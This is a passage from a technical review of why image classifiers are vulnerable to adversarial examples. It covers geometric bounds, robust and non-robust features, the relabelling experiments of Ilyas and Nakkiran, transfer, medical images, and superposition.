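where the z's are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. The network is right everywhere only if all 500 coefficients lie between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points it made no errors on 20 million new ones, and its estimated error rate was below one in ten billion. Yet at least 325 of its coefficients were outside that range. For a random point, coefficients that are too high and too low offset each other and the sum comes out right. An attacker can instead move the point towards the directions where the coefficients are wrong.

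With 50 million training points, all 500 coefficients were correct and the network had no adversarial examples. But ordinary training doesn't necessarily preserve a perfect solution. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network from correct coefficients, further training lowered its average loss but raised its worst-case loss, and adversarial examples appeared after 1,000 steps.

Their theorem connects the error rate μ on the inner sphere to the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. Leaving out constants, this distance is at most

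$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt d},$$

where Φ⁻¹(1−μ) is the number of standard deviations above average that a bell-curve quantity exceeds with probability μ. It is 2.33 for 1% and 4.75 for one in a million. To keep errors as far as possible from everything else, a classifier would have to gather them in a cap around one pole. But in 500 dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the sphere reaches to within about 0.1 of the equator, where nearly all the points are. Cutting the error rate to one in a million only raises the limit to about 0.21.

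The team trained 60 networks of three designs on varying amounts of data. Whenever they could measure the error rate, the average distance was close to the theoretical limit. An eight-layer network with 29 million parameters followed almost the same curve as the simple network.

On this task, then, the only way to push errors much further away is to make fewer of them. The simple network did this when it had enough data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method, which gives a nearly perfect classifier from a modest amount of data, even under attack. It uses the fact that two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about r√2 apart, which is 1.41 on the inner sphere and 1.84 on the outer one.

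The theorem doesn't carry over to MNIST. Handwritten digits vary much more in some directions than in others, so errors could in principle gather at the far end of a direction with a lot of variation. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of such errors that covered 1% of digits but was 6.59 away from a digit on average. For a real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was 1.3. The network could therefore have been about five times as robust without making fewer mistakes, so geometry can't fully explain its fragility.

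### Bounds for other kinds of data

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, replaced the sphere with a generative model, a program that turns a list of random numbers into an image. They assumed the model is smooth, meaning that the image moves at most a distance L for each unit that the list moves. If no class contains more than half of the images, any classifier changes its answer within a distance of 2L for more than 80% of them. A typical image made from k random numbers has a length of about √k on the same scale, so 2L is small by comparison when k is large and L is not. They also proved that two accurate classifiers share many of these perturbations, which helps explain why an adversarial example made for one model often fools another.

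The researchers trained a generator on CIFAR-10 that made each image from 100 random numbers. Their theorem guaranteed that, for a quarter of the images, a change of at most 10% of a typical image's length would be enough to alter any classifier's answer. For an ordinary network, the measured figure was 0.02%. Adversarial training raised it to 0.2%, which is still 50 times smaller than the theorem's limit.

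The theorem also counts every change of answer, even when the image has become something else. If the generator can smoothly turn a cat into a dog, even a perfect classifier has to change its answer somewhere in between. Fawzi and colleagues point out that their result would also apply to human vision. They argue that if people are robust to small changes, natural images cannot come from a generator that is both smooth and very high-dimensional.

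Mahloujifar and colleagues extended the argument to any space where concentration of measure holds. If a classifier is wrong on a fixed share of inputs, each made up of d independent parts, changing about √d of those parts is enough to reach an error. For an input of 10,000 independent yes-or-no answers, that means changing on the order of 100 answers. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, though, and Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether concentration of measure holds for natural images.

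Shafahi and colleagues proved a bound for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. For any class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of all possible images, the share of images that it either misclassifies or can be made to misclassify within an L2 distance of ε is at least

$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

U is the highest density of the class's images, relative to the density of images spread evenly over the whole space. If the class's images are spread evenly, U is 1 and the bound at ε = 1 is 99.97%, even though 1 is a small distance in the space of CIFAR-10 images, whose opposite corners are about 55 apart. But a class spread this evenly would consist of random static. Once U exceeds about 3,400, the bound at ε = 1 falls below zero and no longer provides any guarantee. Images of real objects occupy a very small part of the space, so U for a class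 of them could be extremely large.

The arrangement of the data matters more than the number of dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels, and proved that the best achievable robustness, measured in L2, grows in proportion to the width of the image. Extra pixels alone therefore make the task no harder, as Tanay and Griffin had found for a linear classifier. Adversarially trained networks followed this rule closely, and those trained on 112 by 112 images tolerated perturbations twice as large as networks trained on 56 by 56 images did. Ordinary networks became more fragile as the images grew, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to weak training rather than geometry.

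Shafahi and colleagues also compared networks trained on 56 by 56 MNIST digits with networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have nearly the same number of values per image (3,136 and 3,072). The networks for photographs were far more fragile, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues think this is because photographs are more varied and complex, but the two collections also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show that complexity is the cause. For example, most MNIST pixels are almost completely black or white, which makes small perturbations easier to remove.

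### What errors in random noise imply

Nobody has an exact mathematical description of natural images, but random noise does have one. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, therefore applied the same geometry to noisy copies of a single image. To make a copy, they added a random amount to every value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose the network misclassifies a share μ of these copies. If the decision boundary is flat, its distance from the original image is

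$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu).$$

Only the component of the noise directed at the boundary can move a noisy copy across it, and that component has standard deviation σ in any number of dimensions. If σ is 0.1 and the network gets 1% of copies wrong, the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33, or 0.23, away. The whole noise vector is much longer because it has a component in every direction. In 3,072 dimensions its length is about 0.1 × √3072, or 5.5, so a chosen perturbation less than one-twentieth as long can reach an error. In three dimensions the noise would have a length of only 0.17, less than the distance to the boundary. The same formula applies to the spheres, where each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1/√d.

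Networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the prediction on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the flat-boundary prediction. In one example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. By the formula, the nearest poodle error should be 0.246 away, and an attack found one at 0.189. But when any wrong label counted, the attack found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. A distance estimated from how often noise causes one kind of error can therefore be much larger than the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

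At least half of the noisy copies themselves must lie within σΦ⁻¹(1−μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary. A flat boundary is the best possible case, and the five networks that Ford and colleagues tested were close to this limit. Given how often these networks fail on noisy images, it would be surprising if those images had no adversarial examples nearby. The remaining question is why the networks make so many mistakes on noisy images. Training on noise helps, but not enough. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of up to σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training images but only 77.5% on new images with the same noise.

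The reverse inference doesn't hold. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* points out that random testing can miss adversarial examples even when the boundary is close. If a flat boundary is 0.5 away, noise with σ = 0.1 crosses it only about once in 3.5 million attempts, yet an attacker has to move the input less than a tenth as far as the noise does. A network can also become more robust to small perturbations without handling noise any better. Ford and colleagues found this in Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, which has a boundary that doesn't fit the flat model.

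### Data confined to small regions

People seem to recognise photographs well despite small perturbations. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, take this as evidence that robust classifiers for natural images exist, although human robustness is imperfect. If such classifiers exist, natural images must violate some assumption of the impossibility theorems. Pal and colleagues think it is the assumption that the data are spread out.

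Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are packed into a tiny part of the space. An image is safe from perturbations of size ε only if it lies inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class, at least ε from the edge. In high dimensions, almost all of a region's volume is close to its edge, so the safe images must fit into the small volume that remains. For example, a ball in 3,072 dimensions keeps only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume if its radius shrinks by 1%. Pal and colleagues call such data "concentrated", which is confusing because the bounds that follow from concentration of measure may not apply to them.

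A robust classifier exists if each class is packed into its own small region and few images from other classes lie within 2ε of that region. The classifier can then give the same answer throughout each region and for a distance of ε around it. Tight packing alone isn't enough, because two classes could be packed into the same small region.

Pal and colleagues illustrate this with an example on the sphere. One class lies within 0.1 of a chosen point and becomes extremely dense towards it, while the other is spread evenly over the rest. A flat boundary between the two classes is robust. Shafahi's bound is still correct, but it guarantees nothing here because the density has no upper limit.

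*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises a related objection. The natural images of a class may be a tiny fraction of all the inputs that a network assigns to it. If they all lay deep inside that region, it wouldn't matter that most of the region's volume is near the edge. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a broad account of deep-learning theory, presents the sphere bound as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. The measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10 support that view, because real networks are many times more fragile than the bounds require. The theorems show that in high dimensions even a small error rate can leave most inputs close to an error, but they don't explain why training puts boundaries so close to natural images.

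### What it takes to learn a robust classifier

A robust classifier may exist and still be hard to learn. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a simple two-class task. The class averages are opposites, with each coordinate about 1 in size. Every example is its class average plus noise, whose standard deviation in each coordinate can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4), where d is the number of coordinates.

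A single labelled example is enough to classify new points with 99% accuracy. The learner uses the example's values as weights, reversing their signs if the example came from the negative class. Each weight is mostly noise, but over d coordinates the small amount of signal adds up while the noise largely cancels.

By the linear argument, the total size of the weights determines how far an attacker can shift the score, and most of that total comes from noise. Averaging n examples makes the noise in the weights √n times smaller, so the attack stops working once n reaches about ε²√d, ignoring constants. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, any method gives a classifier that is wrong about half the time under attack. A robust classifier still exists, with the true class average as its weights, but there are too few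 examples to estimate that average accurately.

The extra data isn't always necessary. In a second task, every value was either +1 or −1. Rounding each value back to +1 or −1 removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is again enough if the classifier rounds its input first. This may explain why robustness is easier to achieve on MNIST. Schmidt and colleagues added a rounding layer to an MNIST network and got close to the best robustness then known at ε = 0.1.

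Their CIFAR-10 network, by contrast, correctly classified almost all of its perturbed training images but only 47% of perturbed test images, compared with about 87% of unaltered test images. A shortage of training data would produce such a gap between training and test accuracy, though other causes could too.

Much of the extra data doesn't need labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the error under attack into wrong answers on unaltered inputs and changes in the model's answer under perturbation. Reducing these changes doesn't require knowing the correct answer, and adding unlabelled images improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) studies cases where more data makes an adversarially trained model less accurate on unaltered inputs.

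Robust classifiers may also have to be larger. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that for a broad class of data, fitting the training data smoothly takes d times as many parameters as merely fitting it. "Smoothly" means that the output never changes quickly as the input moves. A model with P parameters that fits n noisy examples must somewhere have a slope of at least about

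$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{P}}.$$

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so about 50,000 parameters could be enough to fit them. Ignoring constant factors, a smooth fit would need about 150 million. With a hundredth as many parameters as the smooth fit, the steepest slope would have to be at least ten times higher. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that Das and colleagues have since extended the result from squared error to common classification losses.

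This law also depends on concentration of measure, so it may not hold for natural images. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops that assumption and proves a lower limit of only √(n/P), which would allow a smooth fit with a number of parameters proportional to n. Bubeck and Sellke show that a small network can't be smooth on the data they consider, but neither result guarantees that a large one will be.

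Computing time is another possible obstacle. According to Mahloujifar and colleagues, Bubeck and others proved in 2018 that if a robust classifier exists, a few training examples contain enough information to identify it. The proof does not cover how long the search would take, and Pal and colleagues cite several results showing that finding a robust classifier can be computationally hard.

The attacker's problem is also hard in principle, since no known method quickly finds the nearest error for every network. In practice, an attacker needs only an error that is close enough to the original input. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) proves that when inputs consist of many independent parts, an efficient algorithm can find such errors, even for classifiers that are rarely wrong.

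## Experiments on training data: predictive patterns people do not see

The training data itself may be the reason decision boundaries end up so close to natural images. Images may contain faint patterns that predict the correct label. A network learns these patterns because they help it classify images correctly, but an attacker can reverse them with changes too small for people to notice.

### Many weak features

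In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) built an artificial task in which this has to happen. Each example has a label, +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign the other 5%. The other d features are weak. Each follows a bell curve with variance 1 and a mean equal to the label times a small number η.

Suppose there are 3,072 weak features, as many as there are values in a CIFAR-10 image, and η is 2/√3072, or about 0.036. Each weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.4% of the time. Averaging all of them leaves the mean at η but reduces the standard deviation to 1/√3072, so the mean is two standard deviations from zero. The average therefore has the right sign 97.7% of the time, which makes it more accurate than the strong feature.

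An attacker can shift every weak feature towards the wrong class by 2η, which is about 0.07, or 7% of the feature's standard deviation. This moves each feature's mean from η to −η, so their average now indicates the wrong class 97.7% of the time. Reversing the strong feature would take a change of more than 1.

This example also avoids Tanay and Griffin's objection to the linear argument, that the score separating the classes may grow as fast as the attacker's shift. Here the weights are perfectly aligned with the difference between the classes, but that difference is only about 1/√d in each feature, so a perturbation of similar size in each feature can cancel it.

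Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid the problem on this task. If the strong feature is right with probability p, and a classifier has an error rate of e on unaltered examples, its robust accuracy against a budget of 2η or more is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,e .$$

With p = 0.95, this bound is 19e, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. More training data would not help, unlike in Schmidt and colleagues' task, where a robust classifier was merely hard to estimate. In this setting, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because it makes the classifier discard useful information.

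Real images need not behave like this, but linear classifiers trained on MNIST digits showed the same pattern. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on the well-correlated pixels alone also produced a fairly robust classifier. Adding pixels with weaker correlations made it more accurate but less robust.

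### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, extended this idea to deep networks. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the label on average:

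$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\, f(x)\,\big] > 0 .$$

It is robust if the correlation survives the worst perturbation δ within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\,\Big] > 0 .$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second condition. Ordinary training rewards a feature only for its usefulness, so it does not favor robust features over equally useful non-robust ones.

A small example shows why the most accurate classifier may depend heavily on a fragile feature. Suppose feature A averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with variance 1, and feature B averages +0.1 and −0.1, with variance 0.01. The features are equally informative because each class average is one standard deviation from zero. If they vary independently, the most accurate classifier weights each feature by its average divided by its variance, so A gets a weight of 1 and B a weight of 10. This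 classifier is right 92% of the time, but a perturbation with an L2 length of 0.2, nearly all of it in B, can move a class average to the decision boundary.

Ilyas and colleagues proved that adversarial training on data of this kind has the same effect as treating every feature as more variable than it is. This affects features that vary little the most. At one setting of their formula, the weight of B falls to 0.73 and the weight of A to 0.84. The distance to the boundary grows from 0.2 to 0.8, and clean accuracy drops from 92% to 86%.

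This resembles Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary, except that their low-variance direction carried no information about the class. Here, B is as informative as A, so tilting the boundary makes the classifier more accurate on new examples.

### Removing non-robust features from the training images

Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training set to find out whether real photographs contain non-robust features. They could not edit features directly, so they used an adversarially trained network to identify the robust ones. For each training photograph, say of a cat, they picked another photograph at random, say of a truck. They changed the truck photograph's pixels step by step until the network's last internal layer responded to it almost as it did to the cat photograph, and they labeled the result "cat". Patterns that the network did not use were supposed to stay as they were in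 the truck photograph. Because that photograph was chosen at random, those patterns could not predict the label.

They then trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test images. For comparison, they also rebuilt the training set with an ordinary network as the guide. The budgets are L2 distances.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.25 | Robust accuracy at 0.5 |
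|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a partly robust network. The rebuilding procedure alone doesn't explain this, because training on images rebuilt with an ordinary network gave no robustness. Networks with a different design from the one that guided the rebuilding gave similar results, so the images did not simply encode that network's weights.

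The new network was still much less robust than an adversarially trained one. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with L∞ budgets and found an even larger gap. At 8/255, their network had a robust accuracy of 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. To find out why, they used their network as the guide for a second round of rebuilding. The resulting images mostly looked like the randomly chosen starting photographs, as they do when the guide is an ordinary network. Their network had apparently learned non-robust features from images that were supposed to lack them. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the training set alone does not determine which features a network uses, because features also depend on how the network processes an image.

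### Training on images with the wrong labels

Another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues tests non-robust features more directly. They used projected gradient descent (PGD) to perturb each training image until an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigned it to a chosen wrong class. The perturbations had an L2 length of at most 0.5, so the images looked almost unchanged. They then relabeled each image with the wrong class, so a person would see normal photographs with incorrect labels.

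"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" compared two ways of assigning wrong labels to altered training images. One chose each label at random, and the other gave every image the next class in CIFAR-10's numbering, so all the cats were labeled "deer". New networks trained on these images were then tested on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. Accuracy was 63.3% with random labels and 43.7% with shifted labels, compared with 10% for guessing. On a simplified ImageNet with nine broad classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

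The shifted version is more convincing because the visible content of its images consistently points to the wrong answer. A network that learned only what people see would call an unaltered cat "deer". The new network gave such shifted labels only 16.2% of the time, so it must have learned mainly from the perturbations. These contained patterns that the first network used to recognise deer, and the same patterns helped the new network recognise deer in real photographs.

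When the perturbations were made with an adversarially trained network instead, networks trained on the resulting images gave the correct label for only 5.8% of unaltered photographs and the shifted label for 65.5%. They had learned the visible content, presumably because these perturbations contained few useful non-robust patterns.

The random version is flawed because robust features can still weakly predict its labels. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random labels make it useless, but an attack that nudges it by 0.1 towards each new label makes it slightly predictive again. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this effect by training a linear classifier on only ten provably robust features. When trained on the random version, the classifier labelled 23.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so part of the 63.3% may come from robust features. Goh calls this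 a weak lower bound, since more complex robust features could account for more. On the shifted version, the same method gave 6.81%, which is below chance, because the nudge is far too small to outweigh the visible content.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* discusses a further objection, that the second network merely copies the first, a process called distillation. Ilyas and colleagues replied that it cannot be copying weights, since the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs. If it copies features, they say, that is their hypothesis, because the copied features would be useless on real photographs unless they predicted the right class. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) favours another explanation, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

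Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, pointed out that the same effect could let an attacker sabotage training without changing any labels. The attacker adds the "deer" perturbation to every cat photograph and leaves the label as "cat". The network learns to associate the deer pattern with "cat", so it may later call an unaltered deer a cat. This is the shifted experiment with the classes renumbered, so the trained network would give such shifted labels 43.7% of the time.

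### Why attacks transfer

An adversarial example transfers when it is made for one model but also fools another. Transfer lets attackers target systems whose weights they cannot see. In the weak-features model, adversarial examples transfer because every accurate classifier trained on the task depends on the same weak features, so shifting them all towards the wrong class fools every such classifier. Ilyas and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for image networks, which tend to learn similar non-robust features when trained on similar photographs.

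The researchers tested this with five network designs. They first trained each design on the shifted images, whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network. Designs that learned more from the perturbations were more accurate on unaltered test images. The researchers then trained each design normally and measured how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled it. Designs that were more accurate in the first test were also fooled more often in the second.

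The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but five designs are a small sample. Some designs may also resemble a ResNet-50 in many ways, which could make them both better at learning from its perturbations and easier to fool with them. Nakkiran ran a stronger test, using adversarial examples that do not transfer between networks to see whether networks could still learn from them.

### Adversarial examples without useful patterns

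Nakkiran suspected that PGD picks up useful patterns because of how it searches. Suppose an attacker wants a network to label a dog "plane". Planes usually appear against the sky, so the gradient may make the image slightly bluer, which is a real clue to the class "plane". He therefore looked for perturbations that would fool one network f but leave ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, unaffected. All eleven had the same design and training data but different random starting weights. His attack minimised

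$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y),$$

where the first term pushes f towards the target class and the second keeps the other networks at the correct class y.

With an L∞ budget of 8/255, the attack fooled f on 98.6% of images, about as often as ordinary PGD (99.6%). On a newly trained network that was not used in the search, only 0.8% of Nakkiran's examples had the intended effect, compared with 52.1% of PGD's.

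Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment. Networks trained on PGD examples classified 23.7% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 2.5% for networks trained on his examples. The networks trained on his examples gave the shifted label 75.9% of the time, so they had learned from what people see in the images. An attacker can therefore fool a network without using any pattern that helps another network recognise the class.

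The relabelling experiment therefore shows only that the perturbations PGD makes against an ordinary network contain patterns from which another network can learn to classify real photographs. It doesn't show that every adversarial example works through such patterns, or that a network that didn't use them would be robust. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and say they never claimed that useful features are the only cause. They also see Nakkiran's result as support for their explanation of transfer, since the examples that did not transfer also taught new networks nothing useful.

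Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns in the data. Every image is almost uniformly black or almost uniformly white, with a little random noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With pixel values running from −1 to +1, a simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to reverse its classification of almost every test image. The network had still been robust after one pass through the training data, so the fragility came from fitting the wrong labels. Tanay and Griffin had seen the same effect when a linear classifier fitted images of pure noise.

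His other criticism is that the definition of a non-robust feature is too loose. Any robust feature can be made non-robust by adding a very strong response to some pattern that never occurs in the data. The new feature gives the same value as the old one on every real image, so it is equally useful, but a faint trace of the added pattern can reverse it. By this reasoning every data set has non-robust features, so the definition doesn't identify anything particular to photographs. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows such combinations but argue that their experiment excludes them. A network trained on perturbations that exploited only the added pattern would learn that pattern, which wouldn't help it classify real photographs.

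### How common each kind is

To estimate how often ordinary attacks find useful patterns rather than flaws peculiar to one network, Crawford and colleagues trained four more networks with the attacked network's design but different random starting weights. For each successful adversarial example, they measured how much the perturbation changed the four networks' average output, then divided that change by the typical difference in output between real images of the two classes involved. A score near 1 means the other networks respond as if the image had changed class, while a score near 0 means they hardly respond. Crawford and colleagues call examples with scores near 0 "adversarial bugs".

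For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the share of successful examples scoring below 0.1 fell sharply as the budget grew, from 64.3% at 1/255 to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. With adversarial training, the drop occurred at much larger budgets, and the share was 36.6% at 8/255 and 3.5% at 32/255.

The 0.2% figure describes only the adversarial examples that PGD usually finds at 8/255. With the same budget, Nakkiran searched specifically for examples that don't transfer and found them for nearly every image. Crawford and colleagues think PGD favours useful patterns because those patterns most influence the gradient during training.

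The score relies on transfer, so it cannot independently confirm that shared features cause transfer, but Crawford and colleagues also checked it in other ways. They made adversarial examples with ordinary PGD and with Nakkiran's method, then applied small random crops, rotations, flips and colour changes. About 95% of the PGD examples kept the wrong label, as expected if they contain patterns that the network responds to in many positions. About 86% of the examples made with Nakkiran's method, which do not transfer, returned to their correct label.

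They also found that sharpness-aware minimisation affects the two kinds differently. This training method chooses weights for which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. At a budget of 1/255, it reduced the share of examples scoring below 0.1 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average change per pixel needed to manipulate useful patterns stayed at 0.013, or about 3/255, whereas adversarial training raised it to 0.051. Removing flaws specific to one network therefore does not make the shared patterns any harder to reverse.

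### Medical images

If non-robust features are useful on everyday photographs, they may also affect diagnoses based on medical images. *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the random version of the relabelling experiment on five collections of small medical images, changing each pixel by at most 4/255. The new networks did much better than chance on all five. Averaged over the classes, their accuracy was 59.24% on tissue slides with nine classes (guessing gives 11%) and 81.62% on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays (guessing gives 50%).

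This experiment did not include the shifted version, so some of the accuracy could come from the leakage of robust features that Goh described. Comparing ordinary training with adversarial training avoids that problem. On the tissue slides, ordinary training gave 88.55% accuracy and adversarial training gave 76.08%, which is consistent with ordinary networks benefiting from patterns that adversarial training suppresses.

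The order reversed when Mouton and colleagues tested the networks on blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded images. On the tissue slides, networks with ordinary training scored 24.89% and those with adversarial training scored 45.78%. On the retinal scans, the figures were 27.72% and 60.90%. The order did not reverse on the pneumonia X-rays. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels and the degradations were artificial, so the size of the effect in a hospital is unknown. Adding degraded images to the training set might have narrowed the gap.

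### What the patterns may consist of

The relabelling experiment does not show what the useful patterns look like, but texture is one candidate. Geirhos and colleagues concluded in 2018 that networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture rather than shape. Such a network might call a cat-shaped patch of elephant skin an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues also created a version of ImageNet without the original textures and found that training on it helped networks classify images with some kinds of corruption.

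A preference for texture shows that networks can rely on different evidence from people, but texture is not necessarily a non-robust feature. People can see the texture of elephant skin, and a change of 8/255 per pixel is too small to add that texture to an image of a cat.

High spatial frequencies, i.e. brightness changes over very short distances, are a closer match, since they include fine detail that people hardly notice. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss non-robust features because their eyesight is not sharp enough, or because they cannot take in high-frequency patterns spread across a whole image. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which high frequencies helped networks classify new images but made the networks less robust.

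Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. On 5,002 of them, the ordinary network was right and the adversarially trained one was wrong. When they filtered most of the high frequencies out of these 5,002 photographs, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 100% to 23.7%. Under a slightly milder filter, its accuracy on photographs that both networks had classified correctly fell only to 85.1%. Fine detail therefore seems to matter most for the photographs that only the ordinary network gets right. However, those photographs may also be harder in general, in which case many kinds of damage could change the network's answer.

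According to Zhang and colleagues, Li and colleagues argued in 2023 that non-robust features are useful for training on labelled examples but not for other kinds of learning. On this view, the patterns are shortcuts that suit one way of training rather than general features of the images.

### Errors on unaltered photographs

Patterns that are right only on average are sometimes wrong, so they could cause errors without any attacker. Zhang and colleagues looked for such errors in the 2,140 validation photographs (4.28%) that the adversarially trained network classified correctly and the ordinary network did not. They call the misleading patterns "natural jammers". Removing high frequencies corrected the ordinary network's answer on 31.8% of these photographs, as expected if fine detail had misled it.

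When Zhang and colleagues transplanted the fine detail (the high frequencies) from one of these photographs into another that both networks had classified correctly, the ordinary network gave the second photograph the first one's wrong label only 0.17% of the time. They conclude that fine detail misleads the network only in combination with the shapes in the original photograph.

The effect also depends on exactly how the image is framed. After the researchers cropped 2% from the edges and resized the images, 738 of the 2,140 photographs left the group and 873 others joined it. The affected photographs varied from one network design to another, typically overlapping by less than 15%.

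The study does not establish that non-robust features caused the errors, because it reports no comparison between two ordinary networks. Any two networks disagree on some photographs, especially difficult ones. The researchers selected photographs that the ordinary network got wrong, so its accuracy started at zero and no change to the images could lower it. If two ordinary networks produced a similar group of photographs, with similar recovery after filtering and similar turnover after cropping, much of the effect could come from unstable answers near the decision boundary.

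## Experiments inside networks: more features than neurons

Some researchers think that networks store more patterns than their neurons can keep separate, and that adversarial examples exploit the resulting overlap.

### How features share space

When an image passes through a network, each neuron in a layer outputs a number, called its activation. A layer of 512 neurons turns the image into a point in a 512-dimensional space. Researchers who study the inside of networks often assume that each feature, such as fur or a curved edge, corresponds to a direction in this space, and that the point lies further in that direction when the feature is more strongly present. "Feature" is narrower here than in Ilyas and colleagues' definition, which covers any function of the image.

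If all the feature directions are perpendicular, the network can read each feature without picking up any other. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use the term superposition for storing more features than the network has dimensions.

Sharing neurons works well when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. For example, a single neuron can store two features if one makes its activation positive and the other makes it negative. If each feature is present in 10% of inputs, independently of the other, both are present in only 1%. On all other inputs, the next layer can recover both features with ReLUs, which discard activations of the wrong sign.

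With more features, the overlaps are smaller but there are more of them. Suppose feature i has strength a and a direction v of length 1. Reading the activations along the direction of feature j then gives

$$a_j+\sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

The first term is the feature's own strength, and the sum is interference from the other features. The overlap v_i·v_j is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones.

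Suppose the target feature is absent and 99 other features each overlap it by 0.05. An ordinary image might contain three of these at a strength of 1, which adds 0.15 to the target's reading. The network can remove this by subtracting a threshold of 0.2 before the ReLU. But an attacker who activates all 99 features at a strength of 0.1 adds 99 × 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.5, which is well above the threshold, although each feature adds only 0.005. This is the linear argument applied to features instead of pixels. The perturbation has an L2 length of about 1. Activating just one of the 99 features at a strength of 1 would give the same length but add only 0.05.

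Crowding makes the overlaps larger. For 100 directions, the typical overlap can be as low as 0.05 in 80 dimensions, but it is at least 0.2 in 20 dimensions.

### Toy models

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to pass a list of features through a narrower layer and reconstruct it. In one example, five features had to pass through two neurons. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

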